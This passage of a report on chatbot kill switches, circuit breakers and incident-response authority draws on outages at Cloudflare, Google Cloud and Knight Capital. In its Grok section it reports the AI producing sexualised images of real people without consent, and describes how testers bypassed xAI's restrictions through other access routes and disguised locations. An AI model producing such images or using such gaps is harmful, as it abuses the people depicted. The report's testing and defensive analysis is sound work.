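The flag and the page on which staff change it should also run separately from the chatbot. Otherwise, a fault that overloads the bot can lock staff out of the switch. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had this kind of trouble during an outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that customers logging in to the company's control panel had to pass a check by Turnstile, its tool for telling people from bots. The outage took Turnstile down, so customers who were not already logged in generally couldn't change their settings. Cloudflare's own staff also lost time because its security systems kept some of them from the repair tools.

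### Replies and payments already under way

A model may take 20 seconds to write a long answer. If the software checks the flag only when a message arrives, a reply that began one second before the shutdown will continue for another 19 seconds. If the software also checked the flag before sending each sentence, the reply would end almost at once.

Stored replies can keep reaching customers for days after a shutdown. To save money, an operator may store answers to common questions and reuse them without calling the model. If staff block only the model, the chatbot can still send those answers, including bad ones from the hours before the shutdown. Staff therefore also have to turn off the store or delete everything added to it after the fault began.

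Tools can leave actions waiting in a queue. If a bot wrongly approves 40 refunds and the payment system processes refunds at midnight, closing the chat at 6 p.m. doesn't stop the payments. The payment software needs its own flag, which should hold the refunds instead of deleting them, since the queue may also contain refunds the company owes.

### When the software cannot read the flag

If the software cannot read the flag, it can continue with the last value it received, assume "on" (fail open) or assume "off" (fail closed). The programmer has to choose in advance.

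Cloudflare's November outage followed from a bad choice of this kind. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces it to a change in database permissions. The system that identifies automated visitors then received a corrupt configuration file, and Cloudflare's software crashed on reading it when it could have used safe defaults. Traffic failed for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare now wants such components to fail open, so that visitors get through even when the check is broken.

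This default makes sense for a company whose main job is to deliver traffic. It would be dangerous for a chatbot's safety filter, because customers would receive unchecked replies. A refund tool should probably fail closed too. For the chat service as a whole, the software could use the last known switch setting for a few minutes and then change to scripted replies. This would keep the service open during a brief network problem without letting it run through a long one with no working switch.

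Someone can also change a flag accidentally. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change at Google disabled a flag by mistake, and for 8 hours and 42 minutes customers had trouble creating virtual machines in two American regions, according to Google Cloud (2025). An alert whenever a flag changes would make such a mistake easier to find.

### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is software that cuts off a failing component when a measurement crosses a threshold. The name comes from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit, so a "closed" breaker means the chatbot is working.

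| State | What customers receive | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Generated replies | An alarm from the monitor opens the breaker |
| Open | Scripts or human staff | After a set wait, such as 15 minutes, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | Scripts, while the model answers trial messages | If the trial replies are good, the breaker closes. If not, it opens again for a longer wait |

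Most circuit breakers count technical errors, such as requests that get no answer. A few trial requests are enough to test whether such a fault is gone, because a server that is down fails nearly every time. A chatbot that produces bad text may fail much less often. If 1% of its replies are bad, 20 trial replies will all be acceptable 82% of the time, and the breaker will close with the fault still there. It takes about 300 trial replies to have a 95% chance of getting at least one bad one.

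The extra trials also produce false alarms. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate flags about three in 300 replies from a healthy bot, so a breaker that reopened at every flag would rarely close. A person can read those replies in minutes, so it makes sense for the software to open the breaker automatically and for staff to approve closing it. The software can run the trials on copies of real questions and hold the answers for review, so that no customer sees a bad reply.

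O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly and manual ones for problems that monitoring misses or that need careful thought. An operator can use both by letting the breaker and the staff change the same flag.

### Why a rollback may not work

A rollback is possible only if the earlier version still exists. Providers retire old models, and an operator that rents one cannot bring it back. The operator can record each model's retirement date and test a substitute before then. It should also request a fixed version where the provider offers one, because if it always requests the latest version, it may have nothing to return to after a bad update.

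Changes that ship together are hard to undo separately. Suppose one update contains a new model, a new system prompt and a corrected refund policy. If staff roll back the whole update, the old refund error returns. If they roll back only the model, the old model runs with a new prompt that nobody has tested on it. Five separately reversible changes give 32 combinations. Releasing changes one at a time, each behind its own flag, avoids most of these problems.

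Bad replies can also remain in the conversation history. A language model does not store a conversation between messages, so the software sends it the earlier messages each time. If the faulty version gave a customer a refund rule that doesn't exist, and the customer returns after the rollback, the restored model receives that false rule as part of its input and may repeat it. An abusive reply can likewise affect the tone of later ones. A session reset, one of the options O'Brien and colleagues list, solves this by starting the conversation again. The software could instead remove the faulty version's replies.

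### Knight Capital: no way to halt the router

In August 2012 a rollback at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, spread a fault that staff were trying to remove. The SEC, the American financial regulator, described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight sent orders to the stock market through eight servers. A technician copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with that flag started the old function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders to the market even after Knight had bought or sold everything its customers wanted. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to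 four million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight had no procedure for halting this system when it behaved abnormally, although one trading group had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies. Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. Power Peg then ran on those servers too, and the problem got worse.

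From 8:01 a.m. until trading opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of faulty trading, so disconnecting from the market would have been much cheaper than finding the cause first. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A chatbot operator can also guard against Knight's original mistake by deleting old code, giving every new function a new flag, and checking that all servers run the same version.

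### Google Cloud: 40 minutes to apply a switch

Google had prepared a switch before much of its cloud service failed on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a business customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report, and Willison (2025) quotes some of the same text. On 29 May, Google had added code to the software that checks whether requests to its services are authorised. The code had a "red button" to turn it off, but Google had not put the code behind a feature flag, which would have let engineers activate it gradually, starting with internal projects.

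Nothing triggered the new code until 12 June, when a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and the software crashed around the world. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and fully rolled out after 40. In 40 minutes, the chatbot from the earlier example would send about 280 bad messages.

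The smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of the software restarted together that they overloaded a database they all needed, and full recovery took up to about two hours and 40 minutes. Google plans to prevent this with randomised exponential backoff. Each copy waits a random time before retrying, and the typical wait grows after every failure, so the copies don't all return at once. Waiting customers' messages could cause a similar overload in a chatbot if they all reached the model as soon as it came back online.

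Google also took about an hour to post its first notice, because the outage had disabled the page where it reports outages. Some customers got no warning from their own monitors because those ran on Google's cloud too.

### Cloudflare: the switch as the cause

On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare caused another outage by using a kill switch. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were raising a size limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so the engineers turned off its rules with a switch designed to disable single rules quickly. They had used this switch several times before and followed the written procedure.

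But nobody had ever applied it to a rule that ran another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule. A later step in the program then looked for the result the rule would normally have produced, found nothing and failed. The bug had been in the code for many years.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. It affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and staff had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12.

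Turning off one part of a chatbot can likewise cause a new fault in another part that depends on its output. For instance, if staff turn off the search of company documents, the model may receive a question with no documents attached and invent an answer.

Cloudflare had released the December change to all its servers at once. It now plans to release configuration changes in stages, with automatic checks between them, as it already does with new software. Staging could slow down a kill switch, but for a chatbot the delay does little harm. If staff apply a shutdown to 1% of traffic for one minute before extending it to the rest, the bot in the example sends about seven more bad messages. That minute gives staff a chance to notice if the switch itself breaks something.

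Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), one engineer's commentary, still recommends kill switches despite the Cloudflare case, because every system eventually behaves in ways that nobody expected. Staff can respond better if they have more ways to change the system while it runs.

### Grok's image editing, January 2026

In late December 2025, many people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

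xAI could have turned off the editing of photographs altogether. On Friday 9 January, it instead limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This removed the feature from the vast majority of users, Fortune (2026) reports, but experts, regulators and victims objected that it did not solve the problem. The limit also left a way around it. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that people could still make pictures in the standalone Grok app without subscribing.

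X announced more restrictions on Wednesday 14 January. They followed a global backlash, according to Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The @Grok account would not edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. X would also block both the account and the Grok chatbot on X from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Gizmodo found the announcement confusing because the account and the chatbot had different rules. Matthews (2026) points out that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok website.

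Outsiders began testing the restrictions within a day. Matthews and TechSpot (2026) report tests by the technology site The Verge. Matthews also quotes Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit research group AI Forensics. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test by a reporter who uploaded photographs of himself.

| Way of reaching Grok | Restriction | Result of tests after 14 January |
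|---|---|---|
| Grok chatbot on X | Regional block from 14 January | It undressed the male reporter and put him in bikinis (Engadget) |
| X's apps and websites in Britain | Regional block, with a refusal message | The Verge could still undress women, using free accounts (TechSpot) |
| Standalone app | Exempt from the limit of 9 January | It undressed the male reporter free of charge (Engadget) |
| Grok.com | Not mentioned on 14 January | It produced photorealistic nudity (Matthews), and the male reporter did not need an account (Engadget) |

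The restrictions had some effect on what appeared publicly on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that a measure of the abuse on X had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, which the group took as a sign that some safeguards were in place. But on 19 January the group was still finding Grok images of people who might be minors, and reported them to French regulators.

After X's announcement, Reuters ran a larger test in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts for sexualised images, often explaining that the person in the photograph had not consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, found that Grok continued to comply. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, according to Malwarebytes. With so few prompts, chance alone would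 produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so Grok may not have improved between the rounds. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused the same prompts, which suggests that xAI could have blocked them too.

About five weeks after the abuse began, Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualized images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. People could still obtain them in private, so the partial stop had mainly reduced what strangers could see on X.

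The restrictions covered only some of the ways to reach Grok. A flag that the image service checked before every request would have covered the account, the chatbot, the app and the website. The rule of 14 January also relied on software to determine whether a photograph showed a real person and whether the clothing was revealing, so it worked more like a filter, which misses some cases, than a kill switch.

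The regional block was also weak because it relied on where the user appeared to be, which people can disguise by sending their traffic through another country. Even when it worked, it did not depend on where the person in the photograph lived, so a British woman would have had no protection from a user in a country where such images are legal.

Blocking new images would not have removed those Grok had already made. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* relays a WIRED investigation that found sexualised videos of public figures, including the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on Grok.com. It is unclear whether users made the videos before or after the restrictions.

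### Drills and checks from outside

Regular drills could reveal many of these faults before an emergency. In the example of a million messages a day, if staff turned the model off for 1% of customers for five minutes, about 35 messages would get a scripted reply. Staff could measure how long the last generated reply took to end, and confirm that the person on duty at night can log in and use the switch. Cloudflare plans to hold its own exercises more often.

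A drill has to cover each kind of target, since Cloudflare's switch had worked every time until staff applied it to a new type of rule. It also has to cover unusual conditions. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure at a British data centre on 20 October 2026 in which the emergency generators did not start. Six days earlier, a routine generator test had revealed a problem, and staff had disconnected one of the two main power lines for repairs. When the other line failed, the automatic controller still measured voltage on the disconnected one, so it never started the generators. Staff tried to switch the supply remotely, but the same misleading measurement blocked their command. The batteries ran out, and the disruption lasted more than six hours. Staff at the site now practise the revised emergency procedure twice per shift.

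For a chatbot, the equivalent mistake would be a manual switch that works only when the monitor has detected a fault, because staff need the switch most when the monitor is wrong.

After a real shutdown, a dashboard that shows the flag as "off" confirms only that the setting has changed, so someone also has to try the chatbot as a customer would, with an ordinary account and from outside the company's network. Musk invited the public to run a similar test on 14 January, when he asked on X whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. For customer-service bots, a small paid team in several countries would be more reliable and could test the switch before the public did.

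The number of checks depends on what the company has turned off. If it has disabled a function completely, every request should get the same refusal, so one attempt for each combination of route, account type and country is usually enough. Four ways of reaching Grok, with free and paid accounts in three countries, would require 24 attempts. A restriction based on content needs many more, because one refusal is weak evidence that the next request will also be refused. If Grok refused ten varied requests in one combination, up to 26% of such requests could still succeed, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row for each combination, or 7,200 in total.

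## Who should decide to stop the system, and on what evidence?

In July 2025, xAI disabled Grok between three and nine hours after its staff noticed the bot's antisemitic replies. The delay probably came from deciding what to do rather than from detecting the problem. When staff must decide whether to stop a system, they often don't know what caused the fault, how many users it affects or even whether it is real. Perez argues that a kill switch is useless without rules on who may stop a system, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts as evidence.

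### A rule for stopping while in doubt

Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm the bot does in an hour if it is, and S the cost of an hour without the bot. Leaving the bot on during the investigation costs p × H an hour on average. Turning it off costs S an hour, whether or not there is a fault. The company should therefore stop the bot while it investigates if:

p × H > S, which is the same as p > S / H

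Suppose a real fault would do £5,000 of harm an hour and an hour without the bot costs £500. Stopping the bot is worth it once the probability of a real fault exceeds 500 / 5,000, or 10%. A company that waits until it is fairly sure will wait too long, because at a probability of 20% the expected harm from each hour of waiting is already £1,000, twice the cost of an hour's shutdown.

A partial stop lowers the threshold further. If it costs £100 an hour and removes 90% of the harm, it is worth using when p × £4,500 exceeds £100, which means p is above about 2%. The table gives the expected hourly cost of each choice.

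| Probability that the fault is real | Leave the bot on | Partial stop | Full stop | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £50 | £105 | £500 | Leave it on |
| 10% | £500 | £150 | £500 | Partial stop |
| 50% | £2,500 | £350 | £500 | Partial stop |
| 90% | £4,500 | £550 | £500 | Full stop |

In this example, a full stop is the best choice only above 80% if staff know which part of the chatbot is faulty. If there is an even chance that they disable the wrong part and remove none of the harm, a full stop is the best choice above about 15%. Staff who don't understand a fault therefore have more reason to turn everything off, but they may be tempted to keep looking for the cause first, as Knight Capital's staff were.

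Stopping can also have a fixed cost, F, such as the work of briefing staff and bringing the bot back. If a check would settle the matter in t hours, stopping before the check is better than stopping after it when:

p > (F + S × t) / (F + H × t)

With F at £1,000, the threshold is 59% for a ten-minute check, 25% for an hour's investigation and 14% for four hours. So it makes sense to spend ten minutes looking up a complaint before acting on it, but not to keep the bot running through an afternoon of debugging.

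A company can estimate p, the probability that an alarm is real, from its own records. If 3 of the last 20 alarms of the same kind were real, p starts at about 15% when the next one goes off. Finding the bad reply in the company's logs raises p a lot. Failing to reproduce the reply lowers p only a little if the fault is intermittent.

### Where the rule fails

The rule works badly for rare, severe harm. Suppose a companion app might encourage a user's suicide, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million. If the faulty bot has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a death in any hour, H is £2,000 and the threshold is 25%. If the chance is one in 10,000, H is £200, which is less than S, and the rule would keep the bot on even if the fault were certain. No company can tell these two probabilities apart during an emergency. A fixed rule of stopping the bot after one credible report, and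 doing the calculation afterwards, is safer here.

It also gives the wrong answer when the company counts only its own losses. If a false refund rule costs customers £5,000 an hour but they claim only 5% of that from the company, the company's H is £250. It would then lose more by stopping the bot than by leaving it running, even if it were certain of the fault. Air Canada paid Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, but any passenger who accepted a refusal bore the whole loss. H has to include harm to customers and to people who have never used the bot, and S has to include the trouble a shutdown causes them.

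Often nobody knows H, since the first complaint may be the only known case. Staff can then work out how large H would have to be to justify stopping. At a probability of 50% and with S at £500, stopping is worthwhile if H is above £1,000. If a bad conversation costs a customer £20, that is 50 bad conversations an hour, and the person who runs the bot can usually judge whether 50 is plausible. H can also rise quickly if a screenshot goes viral, because other people will try to get the same reply.

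### Machine, employee or executive

The three usual arrangements are an automatic cut-off, an on-call employee who can stop the bot alone, and approval by an executive. The comparison below uses invented numbers. The company has four real faults a year, each false stop lasts an hour, and H and S are still £5,000 and £500.

| | Automatic cut-off | On-call employee | Executive approval |
|---|---|---|---|
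| Time from alarm to stop | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| False stops a year | 24 | 4 | None |
| Harm before the stop, per year | £333 | £5,000 | £60,000 |
| Cost of false stops, per year | £12,000 | £2,000 | £0 |
| Total | £12,333 | £7,000 | £60,000 |
| Who answers for the decision | Whoever set the threshold | The employee, within written limits | The executive |

Executive approval does worst even though the example assumes that executives never make a false stop. The automatic cut-off would be cheaper than the on-call employee only if H were above about £10,700 an hour, because its speed would then outweigh its false stops.

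An automatic cut-off still needs a good measurement, as a hypothetical incident described by O'Brien and colleagues shows, perhaps unintentionally. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's replies are unrelated to the request. Software then restricts the model to a few essential customers because more than 3% of responses are "unsatisfactory". But users see only a tenth of the bad replies, since the rest go to other software. If the 3% refers to all responses, users could mark at most 1.5% as unsatisfactory in that hour, even if they flagged every bad reply they saw, and the cut-off would not activate. It would work if the limit applied only to replies that users can rate. Real users rate very few replies, so a cut-off based on their ratings could easily fail.

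In this scenario, essential customers keep getting bad replies while the security team investigates. By 5 a.m. the team suspects a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further approval because of the level of risk, the scale of the problem and the unknown cause. The example combines an automatic partial stop with a human decision to go further, which is probably the best arrangement for a customer-service bot too. It also shows why the plan has to name someone who can act when senior managers are unavailable.

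Companies can give this authority to more employees. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line pause it, and Amazon's version, which lets customer-support agents flag a product or withdraw it from sale after reports of defects. Letting a support agent stop the chatbot from handling refunds for 15 minutes, until an engineer has looked at the problem, would avoid most of the delay in passing a complaint along.

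But people don't always use a stop control that is open to everyone. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which requires no permission. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. One case can't show why people fail to act, but it is a reason to make a named person responsible for deciding whether to stop the bot, while still letting others stop it.

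The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), assigns the decision in a sample table of roles. An engineer takes the model offline, and an "incident commander" is accountable for that step. The legal team is consulted and the communications team is informed. At a small operator, one person may have to be both commander and engineer at night. The table sets no time limit on the consultation, so a company that copies it should add that nobody has to wait for a lawyer before taking the model offline. The table also gives customer support no role, although CoSAI lists user complaints as one way a company can learn of an incident.

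### The first hour

O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The first hour covers the middle two stages, and it goes well only if the company has already set roles and thresholds. A company could start with three severity levels.

| Level | Examples | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice that could injure someone, sexual messages to a child, another customer's data | One credible report | Stop the bot at once and investigate afterwards |
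| 2 | False refund rules, abuse of customers, illegal advice | A bad reply in the logs, or a sharp rise in a monitored total | Partial stop within 20 minutes, or scripts if nobody knows which part is faulty |
| 3 | Odd remarks, such as those of Woolworths' bot about its mother | Any report | Leave the bot on and investigate on the next working day |

The third level prevents staff from treating everything unexpected as an emergency. Similarly, *Manage*, guidance on AI risk from the American standards institute NIST, notes that performance "inconsistent with intended use" does not always cause harm.

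The timetable below applies to a level 2 complaint. For level 1, the on-call employee uses the switch as soon as they have read the report.

| Minutes | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Support agent or press officer | Saves the reply with its time and any conversation number, and pages the on-call employee directly |
| 5–10 | On-call employee | Answers the page. If nobody answers within five minutes, the paging software calls a deputy |
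| 10–15 | On-call employee | Finds the conversation in the logs, repeats the request and sets the severity level |
| 15–20 | On-call employee | Uses the switch, unless there is now good reason to think the report is wrong |
| 20–30 | A colleague | Tries the bot from outside as a customer and checks the logs for the last bad reply |
| 30–45 | Press officer, support manager, lawyer | Tell customers and staff what is off, and check whether the company has to notify a regulator |
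| 45–60 | On-call employee and engineers | Widen, narrow or keep the stop, and begin looking for the cause |

The deadline at minute 15 matters more than any other step because without it, the on-call employee can always justify another test. If the evidence is still unclear by then, the employee turns the bot off. If the bot causes £5,000 of harm an hour, stopping it at minute 20 means about £1,700 of harm since the complaint arrived.

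The support agent needs permission to page an engineer without asking a manager. The agent also needs a form with a box for "wrong or harmful chatbot reply", so that software can forward the case if the agent does not. Press officers need the same paging number, because they often hear about failures first, from journalists and viral posts. Without a direct route, a warning can be delayed by days, as OpenAI's was in the Australian agency's public inbox.

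Anyone who stops the bot should preserve the evidence. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. Copying files by hand delays the stop, so the software should automatically save the system prompt, the model version and the conversation. The original text is hard to recreate because a language model may answer the same question differently next time.

Out-of-hours cover is a large part of the problem. An office open from nine to five on weekdays is staffed for 40 of the week's 168 hours, so if faults begin at random, 76% of them begin when it is closed. A fault that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday can run for 64 hours before anyone arrives on Monday. A parcel firm may not be able to afford the round-the-clock security team that O'Brien and colleagues have in mind for AI developers, but it could pay two employees to alternate on call, set a stricter automatic cut-off at night, or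 let the bot answer only simple scripted questions until morning.

### What the guidance leaves open

The official guidance also recommends that companies assign this authority, but it is much vaguer about how. MANAGE 2.4 in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. NIST advises organisations to consider this when risks exceed a tolerance threshold, or when nobody can find a workable remedy in time. It also recommends backup systems, regular reviews of the thresholds, and criteria for bringing the system back. NIST is revising the framework.

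NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61 revision 3 (2025), covers cybersecurity. According to CoSAI's summary, it organises the work into governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering, with lessons from each incident used to improve preparation. The guide is an awkward fit for a chatbot that invents a refund rule, since nobody has attacked the chatbot. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, including hallucinations and sycophancy. Raunak and Cihon plan separate recommendations for this second group, but with a focus on national security and public safety, so a delivery company's chatbot that is rude to customers may remain outside the scope.

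CoSAI's list of incidents includes harmless prompts that produce "profane and inappropriate responses", an obvious failure of a customer-service bot. Yet in its initial triage, staff have to confirm that they have a *security* incident, and its six sample playbooks all deal with attacks. Staff could easily decide that a support complaint about a wrong answer doesn't qualify.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, is also for security staff. But OWASP uses Air Canada's chatbot and Microsoft's Tay as examples, so it counts more than attacks as incidents. OWASP acknowledges that there is no widely accepted definition of an AI incident, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes that passage to its clients.

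| Guidance | What it contributes | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Four stages, with automatic and manual triggers | How to divide authority, which they place outside their scope |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | A duty to assign responsibility and set thresholds for deactivation | The thresholds, and who should hold the authority |
| NIST, SP 800-61 revision 3 | A cycle for handling cybersecurity incidents | How to treat a malfunction without an attacker |
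| CoSAI | Named roles for taking a model offline | The decision thresholds, and a role for customer support |
| OWASP | Examples that include ordinary chatbot failures | A definition of an AI incident that the whole field accepts |

Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because a threshold that suits an airline could be reckless for a companion app. But a company can adopt all of these documents and still not know who may turn off its chatbot outside business hours.

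Others are adapting the same material. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, builds on both NIST documents. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, has proposed extending existing incident response to AI malfunctions. Its proposal includes a decision guide for a chief AI officer.

### How many organisations know how fast they could stop?

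The best available survey is a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy. More than 3,400 of them answered. When asked how quickly they could "immediately halt an AI system" after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer (ISACA, 2026).

The European results are similar. ISACA (2026) surveyed 681 professionals there between 6 and 22 February, and 59% did not know how quickly they could stop a system. Only 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

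In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organisation had one and tested it regularly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share with any process at 20%. It is unclear how that fits with ISACA's figures. The 20% may cover only organisations that have a documented process but don't test it regularly, in which case about 32% would have one in total.

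These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The poll asked individuals, and an auditor who doesn't know how to stop the chatbot may have a colleague who does. It covered all AI systems and asked about a security incident, so respondents may not have been thinking of a customer-service bot that gives bad answers. The 32% reflects what respondents believe, and probably few of them have tested it. ISACA also sells courses and certificates in AI security and audit, so it benefits from results that show a lack of preparation, as do the software vendors that publish similar surveys.

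This ignorance still matters, because a colleague's knowledge of a shutdown process helps little in an emergency if the person on duty doesn't know whether one exists. When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% of the global sample named the board or executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% did not know. Responsibility for the harm is different from authority to stop the system, but a company that hasn't decided who is responsible probably hasn't decided who has that authority.

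### Reasons to wait

Shutting down a chatbot immediately sends sales or support requests elsewhere, and the company may owe refunds if it has promised customers a minimum level of service. The harm from leaving the chatbot on is uncertain and often falls on someone else. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions for safety shutdowns into service contracts, so that a guarantee of availability doesn't push a company into restoring a dangerous model.

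They also worry that careful companies will lose customers to less careful competitors. This is a serious concern for a provider whose model runs inside other firms' products, because those firms can switch to another supplier. It applies less to a parcel company, because a customer waiting for a delivery can't move the parcel to a rival when the chatbot is off.

Fear of embarrassment also discourages a shutdown. Customers notice a missing chatbot, and journalists may ask why it has gone, whereas a fault that few people notice may never become public. New York's mayor had publicly promised an excellent chatbot, and removing it would have meant admitting that the project had failed. His successor, who had made no such promise, removed it within weeks of taking office. But the embarrassment can be much greater if a customer posts a bad reply before the operator stops the chatbot.

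For the employee on call, the fear of a false stop may be the strongest of these pressures. Under the decision rule, stopping at a probability of 20% is correct in the first example, even though four out of five such stops will be unnecessary. If managers criticise the employee after each of the four, the employee will learn to wait. A false stop is visible and can be traced to the employee, while the harm from an extra hour of bad replies is spread across customers who may never complain. The company should judge each decision by what the employee knew at the time. CoSAI recommends "blameless" reviews within a week or two of the incident, which serve this purpose if managers actually avoid blame.

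Preparation reduces some of this hesitation. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, credited preparation with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum when the company repaired its Bing chatbot after user complaints in 2023, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Regular drills should also help, because someone who has turned the bot off several times will probably find it less alarming to do so again.

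### Do easy shutdowns invite hoaxes?

If one complaint can turn off a chatbot, people may complain for fun, out of spite or to harm a competitor. Faking a screenshot takes a minute. Frequent hoaxes would also lower p for all later complaints, and staff would start to ignore them. That may partly explain why the Australian agency was slow to pass on OpenAI's warning.

Perez points out that anyone can press an escalator's stop button without cause, and that a sudden halt can injure riders. Perez's distinction between who may stop a system and whose knowledge counts suggests that chatbot operators can avoid this problem by treating customers' reports as evidence without giving customers control of the switch. The on-call employee looks up the conversation and, if the logs show that the bot never sent the reported reply, dismisses the hoax after about ten minutes. For level 1 reports, the bot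 is turned off before this check, so a convincing fake could still cause a short outage.

A more skilled hoaxer can use an elaborate prompt to make the bot actually produce a bad reply. The logs will confirm the reply but also show how much effort it took. If ordinary customers would never write such a prompt, H is small and a partial stop or a new filter is usually enough. If a simple request worked, as when Beauchamp asked DPD's bot to swear, other customers can trigger the same fault, whatever the complainant's motives.

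Automatic cut-offs are more vulnerable to abuse because nobody reads the messages before the bot shuts down. A group that knows what triggers the filter could shut the service down repeatedly. Limiting how much any one account contributes to the total makes this harder, and an automatic partial stop does less damage than a full one.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how common hoax complaints about chatbots are, but even frequent hoaxes could be affordable. If 50 a year got past the log check and each caused an hour's partial stop costing £100, the total would be £5,000 a year. The bot in the first example does that much harm in one hour of a real fault.

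## What happens to users during a shutdown, and when may the chatbot return?

In the decision rule for stopping a bot, each hour without it counts as a fixed loss, S. In practice, S depends on what users can do while the bot is off, and for some services a shutdown can injure people.

Suppose a parcel firm's bot handles 300 conversations an hour, and 40% of its customers ask for a person when it is shut down. That sends 120 people an hour to staff who can handle only 30 more an hour. After a three-hour shutdown, 270 people are waiting, and staff need nine hours to clear the queue once the bot is back. If scripts can answer 60% of these customers, only 54 are waiting after three hours, and the queue clears in under two.

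When a model is shut down, business software that depends on it may stop working. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree beforehand on a substitute, such as an older model without the fault, ordinary software or human operators, at least where an interruption could be dangerous. They also warn that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a substitute.

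If a chatbot shuts down while a user is describing suicidal thoughts, its reply may stop mid-sentence, and the user may take that as a rejection. The closest evidence is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites. People felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. A company can't keep a dangerous chatbot running to give users a warning, but the software can replace the rest of the reply with a prewritten message that gives a crisis line and explains that the user didn't cause the interruption.

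### Tessa: a shutdown after the helpline had closed

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, closed its human helpline and then withdrew its chatbot, Tessa. The dates in the table come from Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) and WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

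| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generates new answers |
| October 2022 | NEDA passed on an outside expert's screenshots of Tessa praising "healthy" snacks, and the text soon disappeared |
| Early 2023 | By Cass's account, NEDA reported a bad generated answer and Cass dealt with it |
| 31 March 2023 | NEDA told helpline staff and volunteers that the service would end, with a move to Tessa around 1 June |
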